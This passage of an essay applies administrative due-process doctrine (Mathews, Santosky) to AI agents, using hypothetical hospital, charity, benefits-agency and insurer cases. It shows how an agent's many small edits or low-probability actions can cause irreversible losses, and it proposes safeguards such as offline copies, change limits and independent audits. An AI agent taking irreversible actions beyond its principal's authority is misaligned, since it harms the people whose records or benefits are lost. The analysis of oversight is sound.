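Waiting can do as much harm as a wrong decision. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the rate fell below 60% when applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of food assistance denials were incorrect or made without proper notice, and people, not AI, had made the incorrect decisions. Martin and colleagues conclude that agencies should match the amount of process to the risk, and they cite *Mathews* as the model. When employees spend time confirming harmless steps, they have less time for people whose claims are waiting.

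This is a strong argument against uniform safeguards, but it doesn't resolve Mashaw's objection, because an agency that measures risk only by money and errors will still give participation no value. Making the agency's system more accurate doesn't resolve it either. Marcus and colleagues point out that quality control may improve decisions while reducing contact between the affected person and anyone responsible. Even a well-designed form, which helps people supply the relevant facts, gives them less freedom to tell their own story.

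A better rule would guarantee that anyone about to lose something important, such as a home, a job or the income they live on, can first respond to the reasons in front of someone with the power to change the decision. The agency would then use the balancing test to decide whether they also need a lawyer, witnesses or a longer hearing. People will disagree about which losses are important enough to qualify, and better data can't settle that. Back payment can't make up for a missed hearing, since it returns the money without having given the person a say.

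### A catastrophe that cannot be averaged

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to perform a maintenance task on its patient records 100 times a day. Each run saves $100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently destroying every copy of the records, a loss the group values at $50 million. The expected loss is $50 a run, so the task appears worth doing.

Over ten years the agent would perform the task 365,000 times and save $36.5 million. The chance of losing everything at some point would be 1 − 0.999999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 31%. The expected loss is still smaller than the savings, but it is an average over outcomes that no single patient or hospital will experience together. The patients whose treatment histories disappear don't receive the savings, and a hospital group that goes bankrupt in the third year won't collect the savings from the remaining seven.

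The group also can't verify the one-in-a-million estimate. Even ten years without an accident would not show that the task was worth doing. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence would be three divided by the number of runs, or about one in 122,000. At that risk, the expected loss is about $411 a run, four times the saving.

The group could avoid the estimate by forbidding its agent to do anything that might permanently destroy all the records, whatever the benefit. But nearly every action on a computer has some tiny chance of causing a disaster, so a literal ban would forbid nearly everything. If the risk were one in a billion, the expected loss would be five cents, and the group would give up $99.95 of value on every run by following the ban. A ban can even cause the loss it was meant to prevent. If the disks are failing, the records may be destroyed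 because the agent refused to risk moving them.

In *Santosky*, the Supreme Court allowed a permanent loss but required more certainty first. The threshold from that case is L ÷ (L + M), where L is the harm of wrongly acting and M is the harm of wrongly holding back. If L is 1,000 times M, the decision-maker must be more than 99.9% sure. That requirement is reasonable, but few people or models can reliably tell 99.9% certainty from 99%.

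For the hospital group, the best rule is a narrow prohibition that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the risk. No agent may hold credentials for every copy of the records. The group keeps one copy offline, so the agent can continue its work without a mistake destroying all the records. This restricts the agent far less than banning the task would.

If an action could cause a catastrophic, permanent loss that no backup or other safeguard can limit, a more thorough review makes the action less dangerous but may not make it acceptable. Review procedures can't resolve whether anyone should delegate such an action to an agent, or take it at all.

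### Two hundred edits

The test is meant for an identifiable action that takes something from someone. But an agent may do harm through many steps that are each easy to reverse. Suppose a charity has an agent tidy its donor records, and the database software keeps only the 100 most recent versions. The agent makes 200 edits, and the charity could undo each one with one click just after the agent made it. By the end, the software has deleted the original database and the versions from the first half of the work.

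One of the early edits merged two donors with the same name. The agent later used the merged record to correct addresses, combine gift histories and remove apparent duplicates. When the treasurer notices, reversing the last edit doesn't separate the two donors, and no saved version lists them separately. The agent's own later edits made the merge irreversible, which is a different problem from another person building on an agent's edit.

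The balancing test would have approved every step. Suppose one edit in 1,000 is wrong and correcting it at once costs $1. Checking an edit would then save at most a tenth of a cent, less than the reviewer's time is worth. But if nobody notices a mistake until the end, and rebuilding the records costs $5,000, the first 100 edits alone carry a 9.5% chance of at least one error and an expected loss of about $480. Saving a copy before the first edit would remove most of this loss for a few dollars.

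Applying the test to the whole task instead of to each edit works for the charity, where the task has a beginning and an end. It is harder when an agent maintains the records all year, or when four agents make 50 edits each and none makes enough to attract attention. The software should therefore count changes to the database, whoever makes them. Without having to evaluate each edit, it could block further changes after 80 until it has saved a separate copy and confirmed that the copy works.

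Small edits can also harm people without taking anything from any one of them. Suppose a benefits agency's agent simplifies the public guidance on who may apply, and removes a minor exception or qualification in each of 200 edits. Each change looks harmless. Over several months, people who would have qualified under the exceptions read the new guidance and don't apply. The agency never refuses them, so none of them receives a notice or has a decision to appeal.

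The agency can restore the old guidance in a minute, but the people who went without benefits may have missed the deadline or moved to cheaper housing. To prevent this, the agency needs a rule that compares the current text with the last version a person approved, rather than with the previous edit, and requires review when the difference becomes large. Better records would help the agency identify which change misled people, but no procedure can fully reverse the effect once they have rearranged their lives around the guidance.

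### Who does the weighing

A court that reviews an agency's procedures has no direct stake in saving the agency money. A private principal usually decides for itself whether review is worthwhile, and may save the time and money review takes while other people suffer the harm from errors.

Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly refuses 4% of claims, each worth $2,000. Reviewing a claim costs $25 and would catch half of these mistakes. Counting everyone's interests, review is worth 0.04 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $40 a claim, which is more than it costs, so it should go ahead. In the insurer's accounts, though, each mistake caught means paying another $2,000, so review appears to cost $65 a claim ($25 for the reviewer and $40 in additional payments) and to save nothing.

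The insurer may reject the review without consciously putting its own interests first. The obvious way to estimate the error rate is to count the refusals that customers successfully appeal. If only half of the wrongly refused customers appeal, the insurer will record an error rate of 2% and value the review at $20, less than its cost. The insurer benefits from not looking for the other mistakes, even though its calculation looks impartial.

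Principals have some claim to make these decisions. They understand their own operations, and an outsider may demand expensive checks that achieve little. In *Mathews*, Powell gave weight to officials' good-faith judgement partly for a similar reason.

But better data will help only if the principal doesn't control what gets measured. Outside auditors provided that check for the IRS's test calls. An insurer could let an independent examiner draw a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The examiner should also report the delays and false alarms that review causes. If people blame examiners only for missed errors, examiners will tend to recommend too much review, and people will wait longer for decisions.

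Liability could also make the review financially worthwhile for the insurer, but only if the insurer had to pay wrongly refused customers much more than their claims were worth and someone regularly looked for such customers.

Even a principal who estimates honestly and weighs everyone's interests fairly does not have the right to decide everything. Suppose Maria weighed her own convenience fairly against Tom's need to travel and concluded that cancelling the whole booking was best. She would still have no authority to give up his seat, so her agent would need to ask Tom first.
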